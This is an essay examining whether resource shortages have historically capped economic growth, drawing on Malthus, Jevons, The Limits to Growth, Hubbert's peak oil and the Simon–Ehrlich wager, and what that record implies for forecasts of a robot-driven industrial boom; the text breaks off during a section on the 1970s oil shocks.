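# Resource bottlenecks and economic growth: the historical record and the prospects for a robot-driven industrial boom

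## What it would mean for resources to cap growth

A resource bottleneck is a shortage of some natural input, such as farmland, coal, copper or oil, that holds an economy's output below what its workers and machines could otherwise produce. Economists have argued about such shortages since Thomas Malthus, an English clergyman, warned in 1798 that food supply could not keep pace with population. Malthus was largely right about the centuries before him. Land did constrain growth in farming societies, as Freethink's *Predictions of resource scarcity have a fundamental flaw* points out, but machinery and fuel were beginning to loosen that constraint when he wrote. Later forecasters made similar predictions about coal, metals and oil, but world output kept growing and is now roughly a hundred times what it was when industrialisation began.

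Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) use that record to defend a much bolder forecast, a robot-driven industrial boom. Today a country can reinvest its output in more factories but not in more workers, so each extra factory adds less than the last. Benjamin Todd argues in 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* that robots able to do any physical job would lift this limit, because the economy could then build its workers too. In Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), labelled a "rough research note", Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar describe robot factories that build more robot factories, and tentatively put the initial doubling time of the robot stock at around a year. Damon Binder, a physicist by training who works for the funder Coefficient Giving, reaches a similar figure from US industrial statistics in *The AI Industrial Explosion*.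 The researcher Carl Shulman describes the same kind of economy, in which machines build copies of themselves, in 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*.

An obvious objection is that such an economy would run short of materials. The reply goes like this:

1. No resource shortage has ever capped the growth of an industrial economy.
2. Three mechanisms explain why. Producers got more output from each unit of a resource, they replaced scarce materials with abundant ones, and they learned to find and work poorer deposits.
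3. Robots better than human workers would strengthen all three mechanisms.
4. So shortages will not stop a robot-driven boom.

This group claims that shortages will not constrain growth for many doublings, though none of them thinks growth on Earth could continue forever. Davidson and Hadshar expect energy to limit how many robots the planet can support well before raw materials do, and Shulman thinks the hardest limit to engineer around is the rate at which the Earth can shed waste heat.

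Many economists doubt the conclusion, though mostly on other grounds. Binder acknowledges that most of them expect AI to add a few percentage points to growth at best. He replies that they are in effect betting against full automation. If so, their forecasts leave open whether resources would cap growth. A reader who shared Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), an interview with Binder, remarked that Binder's analyses show a boom to be possible and "say very little about its likelihood". That seems fair, since the calculations assume that robots can do everything.

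Other sceptics argue directly from resources. Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* quotes the historian Ian Morris, who says that another century of growth at the customary 3.5% would make the world economy about 30 times larger, and that the planet lacks the resources to do this by simply scaling up what exists now. Morris means the kinds of resources now in use, so his point is compatible with premise 2. The ecological economist Giorgos Kallis, as quoted by his critics in Cato Unbound's *How Dematerialization Is Changing the World* (2021), says that the problem is now environmental damage rather than scarcity. *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 report that simulated population, industry and resources up to 2100, started a modelling tradition that continues today. *Exploring the Viability of the Updated World3 Model* (Guliyeva, Bhardwaj and Becker, 2025) examines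 whether a recent version of the report's model can handle the demands of computing and AI data centres.

### Cap, drag and shock

People use "bottleneck" to mean at least three things, and premise 1 is about only one of them. A cap stops output from rising. A growth drag reduces the annual growth rate without stopping growth. A shock lowers output temporarily. Cuba suffered a severe shock in the early 1990s, when it lost its imports from the Soviet Union. GDP fell by 35%, largely because of energy shortages, but industrial output later recovered even though energy imports stayed low.

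Even if resources have never capped growth, they may have slowed it enough to matter a great deal. Such drags are easy to overlook, but they add up. If an economy that would have grown at 3% a year loses half a percentage point to more expensive resources, after a century it is 12 times its original size instead of 20. It has kept growing, but its output is about 40% smaller than it would have been.

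The premise is also weak because any economy that is still growing has, by definition, not met a cap, whatever limit is proposed. How close past economies came to a cap is better evidence. A resource could cap growth without running out. IIED, a London research institute on environment and development, explains in a discussion of mineral depletion that rising extraction costs would choke off demand long before the last tonne was mined. An economy approaching a cap would spend a growing share of its output on getting the scarce material, until little remained for expansion. Industrial economies have spent only a minority of their output on raw materials, which suggests that they were some distance from a cap.

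A cap on one input also need not cap output. Binder calculates that building the equipment and structures for an economy five times today's size would take more oil than is still recoverable with current technology. In that calculation, the economy keeps growing by switching to electricity. With solar panels and batteries at the costs projected for 2030, its maximum growth rate falls from 0.79 to 0.45 a year, which lengthens the doubling time from under eleven months to about eighteen. The cap on oil therefore slows growth without stopping it, provided that another input can replace oil readily enough. Economists call the ease of replacing one input with another the elasticity of substitution.

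For metals, Binder finds a drag on growth of only about two percentage points a year, which adds roughly eight days to each doubling in the economy he considers. The same drag would remove most of the growth in an economy growing at 3% a year, so its importance depends on how fast the economy would otherwise grow.

### Money, tonnes and what is left in the ground

GDP is the money value of the final goods and services that an economy produces in a year. Throughput is the physical quantity of material and energy that passes through it. GDP can grow with little increase in throughput. A household that spends a pay rise on piano lessons adds to GDP but uses few extra materials, while one that spends it on a concrete driveway adds to both GDP and throughput. Resource productivity is output per unit of a resource, and it can rise even while total resource use rises. Kallis illustrates this in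 *Degrowth, Not Efficiency, Is What Matters* (Cato Unbound, 2021) with an elephant, which uses fewer resources than a mouse per kilogram of body weight but far more in total.

Higher resource productivity can even be a symptom of limits to growth. *Interdependence of Growth, Structure, Size and Resource Consumption* (2021) describes a simulated economy in which GDP rises relative to resource use as a result of physical constraints on growth, rather than as a way of avoiding them.

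GDP could in principle keep rising on a fixed throughput of resources if services made up a growing share of it, but this would do little to sustain a boom that consists of building things. In Binder's fastest-growing mix of industries, primary metals rise from 0.6% of output to 6.7% and construction from 4.7% to 19.5%. Such an economy would, at least at first, produce less GDP per tonne of metal than today's.

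The amount of material available depends on whether one counts reserves or geological resources. Reserves are the part of known deposits that companies can extract profitably at today's prices and with today's methods. Geological resources also include uneconomic and undiscovered deposits that people might eventually extract. For copper, Binder cites reserves of 980 million tonnes, total resources of 5 to 6 billion tonnes, and mine production of about 23 million tonnes a year.

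Dividing reserves by yearly production gives 43 years, but this figure doesn't predict when supplies will run out. Reason's *Physical Scientists Are So Darned Cute When They Finally Understand Economics* quotes geologists who note that the estimated life of most minerals has stayed between 20 and 40 years for decades, because new discoveries and cheaper methods keep adding to reserves. Resource estimates grow too. According to MinEx Consulting's *The key drivers behind resource growth* (2010), the copper resource base expanded 25-fold over a century despite steady mining. In a lecture from the Colorado School of Mines (2019), the economist John Tilton estimates that the Earth's entire crust contains enough copper for 120 million years of current consumption. Nearly all of it would be extremely expensive to extract, so Tilton treats availability as a question of cost.

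It also matters what happens to a material after use. Copper accumulates in a way that oil does not. Binder writes that nearly all the copper ever mined is still in use, which is probably too high, since some of it ends up in landfill. He estimates that about a third of the oil extracted so far went into making the buildings and equipment that now exist. People burned the rest in vehicles, boilers and the like. An economy that had stopped growing could in principle reuse its old copper, but it would need new fuel every year to stay the same size.

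Recycling would meet much less of the demand for metal in an economy that doubles every year. Ten years earlier, its stock of machines was about a thousandth of the present size, so scrapping every machine from that time would yield very little metal, and the rest would have to come from mines. On Binder's figures, doubling everything that contains copper would take about 800 million tonnes of the metal, or 35 years of mining at the current rate.

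### Supply plus productivity

A simple identity ties these quantities together. Output equals the amount of a resource used, multiplied by output per unit of that resource. In growth rates, the multiplication turns into a sum:

**growth of output = growth of resource supply + growth of resource productivity**

Here "supply" means the quantity that reaches users in a year, net of any change in stockpiles. The identity holds for any resource, but because it is true by definition, it cannot show what causes what. It does show which term each of the three mechanisms must change. Better extraction raises supply, while efficiency raises productivity. Substitution also raises the productivity of the material that producers abandon, but it adds to demand for the replacement, whose own supply and productivity must then be enough to support the growth in output.

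An economy's doubling time is 0.69 divided by its continuous growth rate, so an economy growing at 3% a year doubles in about 23 years. Suppose that copper supply grows at 2% a year and output per tonne of copper at 1%. Over 23 years, supply rises by a little under 60% and output per tonne by about a quarter, which multiply to a doubling of output. An economy that doubles every year has a continuous growth rate of 69%, so supply and output per tonne must together grow as much in one year as they previously did in 23. If output per tonne still improves by 1% a year, supply has to grow at 68%.

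Not all the forecasts go that far. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review of the debate from the research group Epoch AI, defines explosive growth as roughly ten times current rates. The Foundation for American Innovation puts this at 30% a year, or a doubling every two to three years. Even at that rate, supply and productivity together would have to improve about nine times as fast as they do in an economy growing 3% a year.

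At such speeds, the size of a deposit matters surprisingly little. The table applies three mining growth rates to the copper figures above, using 5.5 billion tonnes as the middle of the range for resources.

| Copper available | Mining stays constant | Mining grows 3% a year | Mining doubles every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reserves (980 million tonnes) | 43 years | 27 years | 5 years |
| Geological resources (5.5 billion tonnes) | 240 years | 70 years | 7 years |
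| Entire crust | 120 million years | 500 years | 26 years |

These figures are not forecasts, since prices would change behaviour long before the end of any row, but they show that doubling the supply of copper allows only about one more doubling of mining. That takes about 23 years at 3% growth, which is plenty of time to look for more, but only one year if mining doubles annually. The 25-fold expansion that MinEx Consulting describes took a century of exploration and engineering, at an average pace of just over 3% a year. The same expansion would sustain annual doubling for less than five years.

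The historical record is better evidence about how large the economy can grow than about how fast. World output has doubled nearly seven times since industrialisation began, so expecting the mechanisms to cope with one or two more doublings is a modest extrapolation. But those doublings took more than two centuries, and nobody has seen the mechanisms work at anything close to a doubling a year. Some analysts worry about speed even at ordinary rates of growth. Arndt and Philibert (2025), who study copper for the energy transition, find that reserves and resources are large enough to meet demand that grows much as it has in recent decades, but they see a risk that mining will not expand quickly enough.

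Shulman replies that a society with a thousand times as many power stations to build would also have vastly more workers and machines to build them, and that humanity has already multiplied its physical production by factors of that order since the Stone Age. If finding ore and improving materials depend mainly on how much effort goes in, a larger robot workforce speeds them up along with everything else, and the number of years available hardly matters. This is the best reason to believe premise 3, but it is weaker for steps that take a certain time however many robots work on them. If a mine takes two years from approval to first output, demand in an economy growing 3% a year will be about 6% higher when the mine opens than when its owners approved it, but four times as high if demand doubles every year.

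## Forecasts of exhaustion from Malthus to peak oil

Much of the confidence that shortages won't stop a robot-driven boom rests on the perceived failure of earlier forecasts. The usual examples are Malthus on food, Jevons on coal, *The Limits to Growth* on resources in general, and the peak-oil writers of the 2000s. Some of these forecasts were more modest than their critics suppose, and one is for a date still in the future.

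### Malthus on food and Jevons on coal

Malthus held that population doubles every 25 years when nothing checks it. He thought British farms might double their output in the first 25 years, but could then add at most the same amount again in each later 25-year period. On those assumptions, after a century there would be sixteen times as many people but only five times as much food. Jason Crawford, in his Freethink chapter on scarcity, points out that Malthus gave no argument for this limit on farm output except that he could not imagine more.

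Malthus thought that population always pressed on the food supply, and that if people did not restrain it by marrying late, famine, disease or war would. He set no date for a collapse. By about 1970, though, output per person had risen more than fivefold in Britain and more than ninefold in the United States, while both populations had at least tripled. Farmers have doubled cereal yields since 1972 while using less than 10% more land. People in richer countries also came to have fewer children, so population stopped growing in step with the means to feed it.

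In *The Coal Question* (1865), the economist William Stanley Jevons worried that Britain's coal would become expensive, not that it would run out, though later writers have often misdescribed his forecast. In the preface he called the mines "literally inexhaustible" and said that fuel might become dear but would "never be positively wanting". British coal consumption was growing by a roughly constant percentage each year. Jevons reckoned that if this growth continued for little more than another century, the average mine would be 4,000 feet deep and ordinary coal would cost much more than the finest coal did in his day.

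Jevons considered the obvious remedies and rejected them. He thought imports could not replace lost British coal and a better fuel was unlikely to appear. More efficient engines would make coal more profitable to use and so raise consumption, an effect now known as the Jevons paradox. American ironmakers, with cheap coal in Pennsylvania, would undercut British ones. He concluded that "we cannot long continue our present rate of progress". Two Royal Commissions later discredited him by treating his projected coal consumption as a prediction, although he had calculated it to show that such growth was impossible.

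British coal output peaked in 1913, and Britain lost its industrial lead. The blog post *the coal question* (2012) therefore counts Jevons as clearly right about British production. Crawford replies that output fell as part of a shift to oil and gas, especially after the North Sea discoveries of the 1970s. That shift explains the later decline better than it explains the peak, which came some sixty years before North Sea gas mattered. But a world war began the year after the peak and disrupted trade, so the date is weak evidence that deeper mines caused the decline.

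Jevons was wrong that Britain could expect no relief. Oil overtook coal as a source of energy, and Britain was a net exporter of energy in the 1980s and 1990s. He was closer to the truth in predicting that industry would move to wherever fuel was cheapest. Because his forecast concerned one country's position, its accuracy is little evidence of whether resources can cap the growth of the world economy. In a robot-driven boom, his argument would apply mainly to where factories are built.

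### The Limits to Growth

For *The Limits to Growth* (1972), Donella Meadows, Dennis Meadows, Jørgen Randers and William Behrens of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) built a global simulation called World3. It links population, food production, industry, pollution and the use of non-renewable resources through feedback loops, in which a change in one quantity eventually affects that same quantity again. They concluded that if growth trends continued unchanged, the world would reach its limits within a hundred years. The most probable result would be a "rather sudden and uncontrollable decline" in population and industrial capacity.

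The numbers that critics quote most often come from a table of reserves and not from the simulation. Suppose that reserves would last *s* years at today's rate of use, and that use grows at a rate *r*. The reserves then last

**T = ln(rs + 1) / r**

years. For copper the authors had *s* = 36 and *r* = 4.6% a year, which gives 21 years. They repeated the calculation with five times the known reserves.

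| Resource | Years left if use stays constant | Years left if use keeps growing | Same, with five times the reserves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | 11 | 9 | 29 |
| Petroleum | 31 | 20 | 50 |
| Copper | 36 | 21 | 48 |
| Chromium | 420 | 95 | 154 |

The periods run from about 1970, so even those in the last column have expired for gold, petroleum and copper. All three are still in production, and copper reserves cover more years of mining now than they did then, because companies kept adding to them. It also helped that copper and oil use grew more slowly than the projected 4.6% and 3.9% a year.

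Critics often charge that the team simply treated reserves as fixed, which is a little unfair. The team described the constant-use figures as misleading and studied chromium with a separate model, in which mining technology improved exponentially, prices rose as the best ore ran out, and users switched to other metals. In that model, mining ended after 125 years, when the remaining 5% or so of the chromium was too expensive to extract. Doubling the reserves delayed this by only 20 years.

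The record of *The Limits to Growth* on other subjects is mixed. Crawford notes that it warned of a desperate land shortage before 2000 if population growth and land use per person did not change, and that it judged population unlikely to go much above 8 billion without a rise in the death rate. Population passed 8 billion in 2022, with a death rate about 40% lower than in 1972. Its forecast for carbon dioxide in the atmosphere was closer, at 380 parts per million by 2000 compared with a measured 370, according to the essay *The Limits to Growth and the Return of Models of Doom*.

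The main forecast of *The Limits to Growth* (1972) has not failed, because its date has not passed. In the standard run, which assumes no change from historical trends, industry has to use more and more of its equipment to extract poorer resources. Less remains for farming, services and new factories, so output falls, and population follows. This would be a cap on growth in the full sense. Herrington puts the sharp decline at around 2030 in *Update to limits to growth* (2021). She also notes that none of the published scenarios turns down before 2000, although critics have claimed since 1972 that the book predicted exhaustion by 1990.

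Gaya Herrington, then at the accounting firm KPMG, compared data on ten variables with four scenarios from the 2004 version of the model. Counting ties, the standard run was the closest match for four variables. A scenario with twice the resources, in which pollution causes the collapse, was closest for six, one with exceptionally fast technical progress for seven, and one in which societies deliberately limit industrial output for three. The two scenarios that matched the most variables both show growth halting within a decade or so of 2020. Earlier comparisons by Graham Turner had favoured the standard run.

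This is much weaker support than it sounds because, as Herrington acknowledges, the scenarios barely differ before 2020. A good match up to then mostly confirms that the model can reproduce past growth. The fraction of non-renewable resources remaining, the most important variable for depletion, follows the same curve in the standard run and in the run with twice the resources. Her figures for industrial output are more informative. In the standard run, industrial output per person had almost stopped growing by the last five years of data, but actual output per person was still rising.

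Nebel, Kling and colleagues (2023), in *Recalibration of limits to growth*, used an algorithm to adjust 35 of the model's parameters to match about 50 years of data as closely as possible. The adjusted model still collapses, between 2024 and 2030, and resource depletion is still the cause.

There are good reasons not to rely on this result. The best-fitting labour force participation rate is 102%, which is impossible. Although the overall error falls by 18%, the new version fits the resource data slightly worse than the standard run. Nebel and colleagues also had to use fossil fuel consumption as a proxy for all non-renewable resources, and consumption data don't measure how much is left in the ground. They warn that the timing of the peak is unreliable and that the model's relationships hold only while the variables are rising.

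Others object to World3 itself. The economist Robert Solow argued that it lacked a price mechanism, through which scarcity would encourage people to find substitutes. Vaclav Smil, quoted on the University of Leeds' *Limits To Growth* page, thought it meaningless to lump together liquid oil, which is limited but easy to replace, and phosphate rock, which is irreplaceable but immensely abundant. According to *Modelling Complexity for Policy* (2013), the team had to tune some very sensitive parameters to obtain the published results. *The Limits to Growth and the Return of Models of Doom* reports that when researchers at the University of Sussex started the simulation in 1850 instead of 1900, the simulated world collapsed in 1970.

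Defenders answer that the model was never meant to predict an exact date. Turner repeated the parameter changes that critics had proposed and found that they altered the path without preventing overshoot and collapse. That seems right as a description of the model, but a simulation with a finite stock of resources, growing demand and no prices will tend to collapse whatever its settings, so its repeated collapse is poor evidence about the world. Whether world industry declines around 2030 will be better evidence.

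### Hubbert and peak oil

People had forecast the end of oil long before the 1970s. In 1909 the US Geological Survey concluded that American output would reach zero by about 1935 if production kept growing as it had, and repeated the forecast for almost twenty years. Crawford cites a search of 1920s newspapers that turned up more than a thousand articles predicting an oil crisis. Then drillers found large fields in Oklahoma and Texas, and later even larger ones in the Middle East.

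M. King Hubbert, a geologist at Shell, made a more careful forecast in *Nuclear Energy and the Fossil Fuels* (1956). He reasoned that output from a finite stock must rise from zero and eventually return to zero, and he drew a bell-shaped curve whose area equalled all the oil that anyone would ever extract. Later writers often used a logistic version:

**yearly output = k × Q × (1 − Q/U)**

Here *Q* is the oil extracted so far, *U* is the total that will ever be extracted, and *k* is the growth rate in the early years. Output peaks when half of *U* has been extracted. As with copper reserves, doubling *U* delays the peak by only one doubling time at the early growth rate. Hubbert put the American total at 150 to 200 billion barrels, and using the higher figure instead of the lower moved the peak only from 1965 to about 1970.

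American output did peak in 1970 and then declined for decades, which made Hubbert famous. His forecast for the world, a peak around 2000 based on a total of 1,250 billion barrels, failed. The American decline also reversed once companies learned to extract oil from shale, and in 2024 the country produced a record 4.8 billion barrels. Hubbert had estimated fairly well the oil recoverable with the methods of his time, but he mistakenly treated *U* as fixed by geology alone, when it also depends on price and technique.

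In the 2000s a group of writers revived his argument for the world as a whole. In 2005, when oil cost about $65 a barrel, one of them, the investment banker Matthew Simmons, bet $5,000 that it would average at least $200 in 2010, in 2005 dollars. The journalist John Tierney took the other side, in a column that *Keeping Tabs on Economic Bets* reproduces. Oil averaged roughly $80 in 2010. Prices of oil and other commodities had been high for several years, but Schwerhoff and Stuermer (2019), in *Non-Renewable Resources, Extraction Technology and Endogenous Growth*, attribute this to unexpectedly strong demand from China.

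### What the forecasters got wrong

The usual explanation for why these forecasts failed is that they treated reserves as a fixed stock. That fits the Geological Survey's forecasts, the reserve table in *The Limits to Growth* and, less obviously, Hubbert's *U*, the total amount of oil that could ultimately be recovered. Reserves include only known deposits that are profitable to extract, so a shortage that raises the price also enlarges them.

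The diagnosis fits Malthus and Jevons less well. Malthus allowed farm output to grow, just not fast enough, and Jevons thought there was always more coal further down. All of them assumed that demand would grow exponentially and that improvements in supply would come more slowly or not at all. Any calculation based on those assumptions eventually produces a crisis, however large the initial stock.

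The forecasters also overestimated demand, which is one reason some of their forecasts failed and one that optimists tend to overlook. Birth rates fell, and the use of copper and oil grew more slowly than the MIT team had projected. In a robot-driven boom, rising productivity would not slow the growth of the workforce. An economy that can build its workers would add them about as fast as its output allowed, much as Malthus imagined people would multiply, and its demand for metal would grow faster as a result.

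### The Simon–Ehrlich wager

The most famous test of scarcity forecasts is a bet. In 1980 the biologist Paul Ehrlich, who had predicted imminent shortages, accepted a challenge from the economist Julian Simon, who thought human ingenuity made resources effectively unlimited. Ehrlich chose copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten, and notionally bought $200 worth of each. If the inflation-adjusted price of the bundle rose over ten years, Simon would pay him the increase, and if it fell, Ehrlich would pay Simon the difference.

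The bundle of metals lost more than half its value, and in 1990 Ehrlich paid Simon about $570. According to Blackman in *Wanna bet on that hypothesis?*, that was how much the price of $1,000 worth of metals had fallen over the decade.

Simon was lucky in the dates of his bet. Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2009), in *Luck or Skill?*, examined the prices of the same five metals from 1900 to 2007 and found that Ehrlich would have won most such bets, by a wide margin. Hannah Ritchie of Our World in Data repeated the exercise decade by decade in 2024. According to Econlib's *A Longer Term Simon Ehrlich Bet*, she found that prices swung so much that the winner changed from one decade to another. According to the investor Jeremy Grantham, extending the original bet to 2011 would have reversed the result for four of the five metals.

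This doesn't mean that metals became steadily scarcer over the century. If prices climb slowly for many years and then crash, most ten-year bets will favour the person who expects a rise, even though the price ends up where it began. A ten-year price change mostly reflects whether mine output happened to be mismatched with demand at the start and end of the decade. It is a poor measure of how much metal is left, so neither man should have taken the bet as a test of his theory.

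Ehrlich and the climate scientist Stephen Schneider later proposed a second set of wagers, and Simon declined. He said he would rather bet on "measures of actual welfare", such as life expectancy and food supply. *Truth Serum* counts these measures as a clear win for Simon. That is probably correct, but copper can still become more expensive while people live longer and eat more.

### Three centuries of prices

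Long price series are better evidence than prices from any single decade. Harold Barnett and Chandler Morse began this line of research with *Scarcity and Growth* (1963). They found that between 1870 and 1957 American producers needed less and less labour and capital to produce a unit of minerals or farm products, but not of forest products.

Schwerhoff and Stuermer assembled data on 65 non-renewable resources going back to 1700. The world extracted about 3.3 million tonnes of them in 1700 and 21 billion tonnes in 2015, an increase of more than 6,000-fold. Inflation-adjusted prices fluctuated strongly over the same period, but the average price of metals and other minerals fell, most steeply around the start of the 20th century. Fossil fuel prices show no long-run trend, apart from a marked rise since the 1970s that Schwerhoff and Stuermer attribute to oil and gas producers restricting competition.

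David Jacks, however, studied 30 commodities over 160 years in *From Boom to Bust* (2013) and found that real prices had risen modestly since 1950. The measured trend depends on the starting year, the correction for inflation, and whether a minor metal counts as much as oil, as it does in the simple averages that Schwerhoff and Stuermer use. They concede that the literature is not conclusive.

This disagreement has limited bearing on the question of a cap, since a modest rise is at most a sign of a growth drag. The share of income spent on resources is a better guide to how near a cap is. Schwerhoff and Stuermer put the share of non-renewable resources in world GDP at under 0.5% until the early 19th century and about 3% by the early 20th. It has since jumped twice, during the oil crises of the 1970s and 1980s and again between about 2005 and 2010. The share of metals and other minerals has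 shown no trend for 120 years.

The price record therefore supports the optimists on how much the world can extract. A 6,000-fold increase, or more than twelve doublings, came without a lasting surge in price. But the doublings averaged about 25 years each, and the jump after 2005 suggests that even an unexpected acceleration in one large country can strain supply for several years.

### How much failed forecasts can prove

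Crawford quotes the psychologist Steven Pinker, who argues that when predictions of disastrous shortages keep failing, either humanity has had a series of miraculous escapes or the reasoning behind the predictions is flawed. This argument is persuasive against forecasts that divide reserves by yearly use to predict when a resource will run out, but it is much weaker as a case that no shortage will ever cap growth.

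The failures of past exhaustion forecasts are not independent. A thousand newspaper articles from the 1920s amount to one forecast about one commodity. The forecasts about coal, oil and metals also failed during a single run of industrial growth, and cheap energy and expanding science helped avert exhaustion in every case. If those conditions changed, many forecasts could come true together.

People also remember the forecasts that failed most dramatically. Hubbert's date for the peak in American oil production held up for nearly forty years before shale made it look wrong, and Jevons foresaw Britain's loss of its lead half a century ahead. Nobody seems to have compiled a fair tally, which would include predictions like these and the routine ones about individual mines and oil fields that ran out on schedule.

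Some warnings did not come true because people acted on them. The chemist William Crookes warned in 1898 that the world would run short of nitrogen for fertiliser, and other chemists then found out how to make fertiliser from nitrogen in the air. Rising prices also prompt people to act, even when nobody has given a warning. The danger may therefore have been real and people may have done the work to avert it, a possibility Pinker omits when he offers a choice between miracles and bad reasoning. If so, past success is evidence about future success only where people, or robots, have enough time to do the work.

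Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for estimating the chance that an unbroken run continues, gives a crude estimate of how likely growth is to continue. If one knew only that world output had doubled seven times without meeting a cap, the rule would put the probability of getting through the next *m* doublings at 8/(8 + *m*). That is 89% for one more doubling but only 44% for ten, which would make the economy about a thousand times larger. These figures shouldn't be taken as forecasts, because they ignore what is known about geology and physics. But they suggest that the failure of past predictions of exhaustion can't justify confidence in many further doublings, which has to come from that knowledge.

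Speed is the larger problem. The discoveries in Oklahoma and Texas that averted an American oil shortage came ten to twenty years or more after the Geological Survey's first warning. That was soon enough because demand took many years to double. If demand doubled every year, new supplies would have to arrive within months. A vast robot workforce might manage that, as Shulman expects, but the forecasts on the list, failed or otherwise, provide no test of it.

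## When scarce resources did hold output back

Forecasts of exhaustion have a poor record, but some actual shortages did serious damage. The worst and oldest was the shortage of land, which limited how much the world could produce for thousands of years, until about 1800.

### Land before coal

The historian E. A. Wrigley, in *Energy and the English Industrial Revolution* (2010), calls pre-industrial economies "organic" because nearly everything in them came from plants and animals. Land supplied food, wool and flax for clothes, hay for horses, and wood for building and fuel. Ironmakers needed land too, since they smelted ore with charcoal, which is made from wood. Land used to grow wheat could not also grow trees, so industries that wanted more fuel competed with food production for land.

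Better farming did raise output, but population growth absorbed most of the gain. When food was plentiful, people married earlier and more of their children survived. More workers then shared the same land, and income per person fell back. The process ran in reverse after the Black Death, which killed up to half of England's people in the late 1340s. In the wage series that the economic historian Gregory Clark published in 2005, building workers' real wages roughly doubled over the following century. By 1600 the population had largely recovered and most of the wage gain had gone.

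Quamrul Ashraf and Oded Galor found in *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch* (2011) that, up to the year 1500, countries with better land or more advanced technology had denser populations but not noticeably richer people. Population growth did not always cancel out gains in income, though. Stephen Broadberry and colleagues estimate in *British Economic Growth, 1270–1870* (2015) that English output per person about doubled between 1270 and 1700.

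A simple model shows how land slowed growth. Suppose that population always adjusts until income per person returns to some fixed level. In the long run,

**growth of output = growth of technique ÷ land's share of income**

where "technique" means how much people can produce from a given amount of land and labour. If landowners receive a third of income, a 10% improvement in technique eventually supports a third more people at the old standard of living. World population roughly quadrupled between AD 1 and 1800, so if living standards barely changed, output doubled about once every nine centuries. On this model, technique was improving by less than 0.03% a year.

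At any given level of technology, then, land did cap output, and the cap rose very slowly. This is consistent with the claim that no shortage has ever capped an *industrial* economy, but it means that efficiency, substitution and better extraction have generally relieved scarcity quickly only in about the last two centuries.

### Did the escape depend on coal?

Wrigley argues that England escaped because it burned coal. A coal seam stores sunlight that plants captured over millions of years, so miners could supply heat without taking land from farmers. Coal provided about a tenth of the energy used in England and Wales in the 1560s and more than nine tenths by the 1850s. Wrigley calculates that replacing coal with wood would have taken about 11 million acres of woodland in 1800, roughly a third of England. By 1850 it would have taken 48 million acres, one and a half times the area of England.

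Clark and David Jacks, by contrast, inferred in *Coal and the Industrial Revolution, 1700–1869* (2007) that England's coal reserves made a negligible contribution to incomes. Their evidence was the low rents that mine operators paid landowners for the right to dig. Landowners could have charged much more if coal in the ground had been very valuable. Clark and Jacks also found that coal output rose mainly because demand grew, and that mines could have expanded in the same way at any time before 1760. On this view, the growth in coal output was more a result of industrial growth than a cause of it.

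The rents are good evidence of what one more coal seam was worth, but weaker evidence of what the country would have lost without any coal, because an abundant resource earns little rent even if people depend on it completely. To conclude that this larger loss would have been small, one must also assume that wood, water power and imports could have replaced coal at modest cost. That seems plausible for 1760 but is hard to believe for 1850, given Wrigley's acreages, unless foreign forests had supplied most of the missing fuel.

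Rents also wouldn't measure any effect that cheap coal had on invention. Robert Allen, in *The British Industrial Revolution in Global Perspective* (2009), argues that British firms had an unusual reason to develop steam engines, because labour was expensive and coal was cheap. The first engines wasted so much fuel that they were profitable only at the pithead. Engineers then improved them until they were worth using elsewhere. Nobody would have had much reason to build the early versions in a country without cheap coal.

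The best statistical evidence comes from Alan Fernihough and Kevin O'Rourke's *Coal and the European Industrial Revolution* (2021). They compared the growth of European cities at different distances from coalfields, before and after coal-using technologies became available. People may have searched harder for coal near growing cities, so Fernihough and O'Rourke also used the location of Carboniferous rocks, which formed long before cities existed. Coal began to have a strong effect on city size around 1800, and they estimate that it explains at least 60% of the growth of European cities between 1750 and 1900. Some of that growth must have displaced growth in places without coal, so the effect on Europe as a whole was probably smaller.

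David Stern and Astrid Kander's *The Role of Energy in the Industrial Revolution and Modern Economic Growth* (2012) suggests how both sides could be partly right. In two centuries of Swedish data, they found that growth in energy supply contributed a great deal to output while energy was scarce, and much less after 1950, when it was plentiful. Coal was probably far more important than one would infer from its rent. But nobody has shown that growth would have stopped without coal, rather than continued more slowly on wood, water and wind.

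### Why losing some of an input usually costs little

Most shortages since then have reduced output by surprisingly little. Suppose an economy spends 5% of its income on oil and loses 10% of its supply. Firms buy oil until another barrel would add no more to the value of their output than it costs, so the last barrel they buy is worth roughly its price. When supply falls, firms give up the least valuable uses first. The loss is therefore about 10% of 5%, or 0.5% of output. Economists call this result Hulten's theorem, after Charles Hulten, who proved a general version in 1978.

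The rule is reliable only for small losses. Lawrence Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, mocked its careless use in a 2013 speech, with electricity as his example. Losing 80% of US electricity would stop almost everything, but applying the rule mechanically would give a loss of only about 3% of GDP, because electricity was about 4% of the economy.

David Baqaee and Emmanuel Farhi's *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks* (2019) accounts for something the rule leaves out, which is that an input's share of income can change as a shortage deepens. Users give up increasingly valuable uses of the input, and its price rises. If the elasticity of substitution is below 1, the price rises proportionally more than the quantity falls, so spending on the input takes a growing share of income and each further barrel lost does more harm than the one before. A better approximation therefore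 multiplies the lost supply by the average of the input's share before and after the shock.

The table applies the standard constant-elasticity model to an input that starts with a 5% share. Its entries are percentages of output lost, assuming all other workers and machines stay fully employed.

| Supply lost | Elasticity of 1 | Elasticity of 0.5 | Elasticity of 0.1 | No substitution at all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
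| 10% | 0.5% | 0.6% | 0.8% | 10% |
| 30% | 1.8% | 2.1% | 8.3% | 30% |
| 50% | 3.4% | 4.8% | 31% | 50% |

The rule works fairly well for a 10% loss of supply unless substitution is almost impossible, but the effect of losing half the supply depends heavily on the elasticity of substitution. That elasticity tends to increase with time. A driver can't do much about the price of petrol this week, but can buy an electric car within a few years. A sudden shortage therefore does more damage than a slow one of the same size.

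### The oil shocks of 1973 and 1979

In October 1973 Arab oil producers cut their output and stopped shipments to the United States and some other supporters of Israel. The price of oil roughly quadrupled within months, and it more than doubled again after the Iranian revolution of 1978–79 and Iraq's invasion of Iran in 1980. In *What Is an Oil Shock?* (2003) the economist James Hamilton estimated that the three disruptions initially cut world production by 7.8%, 8.9% and 7.2%, before other producers made up part of the losses.

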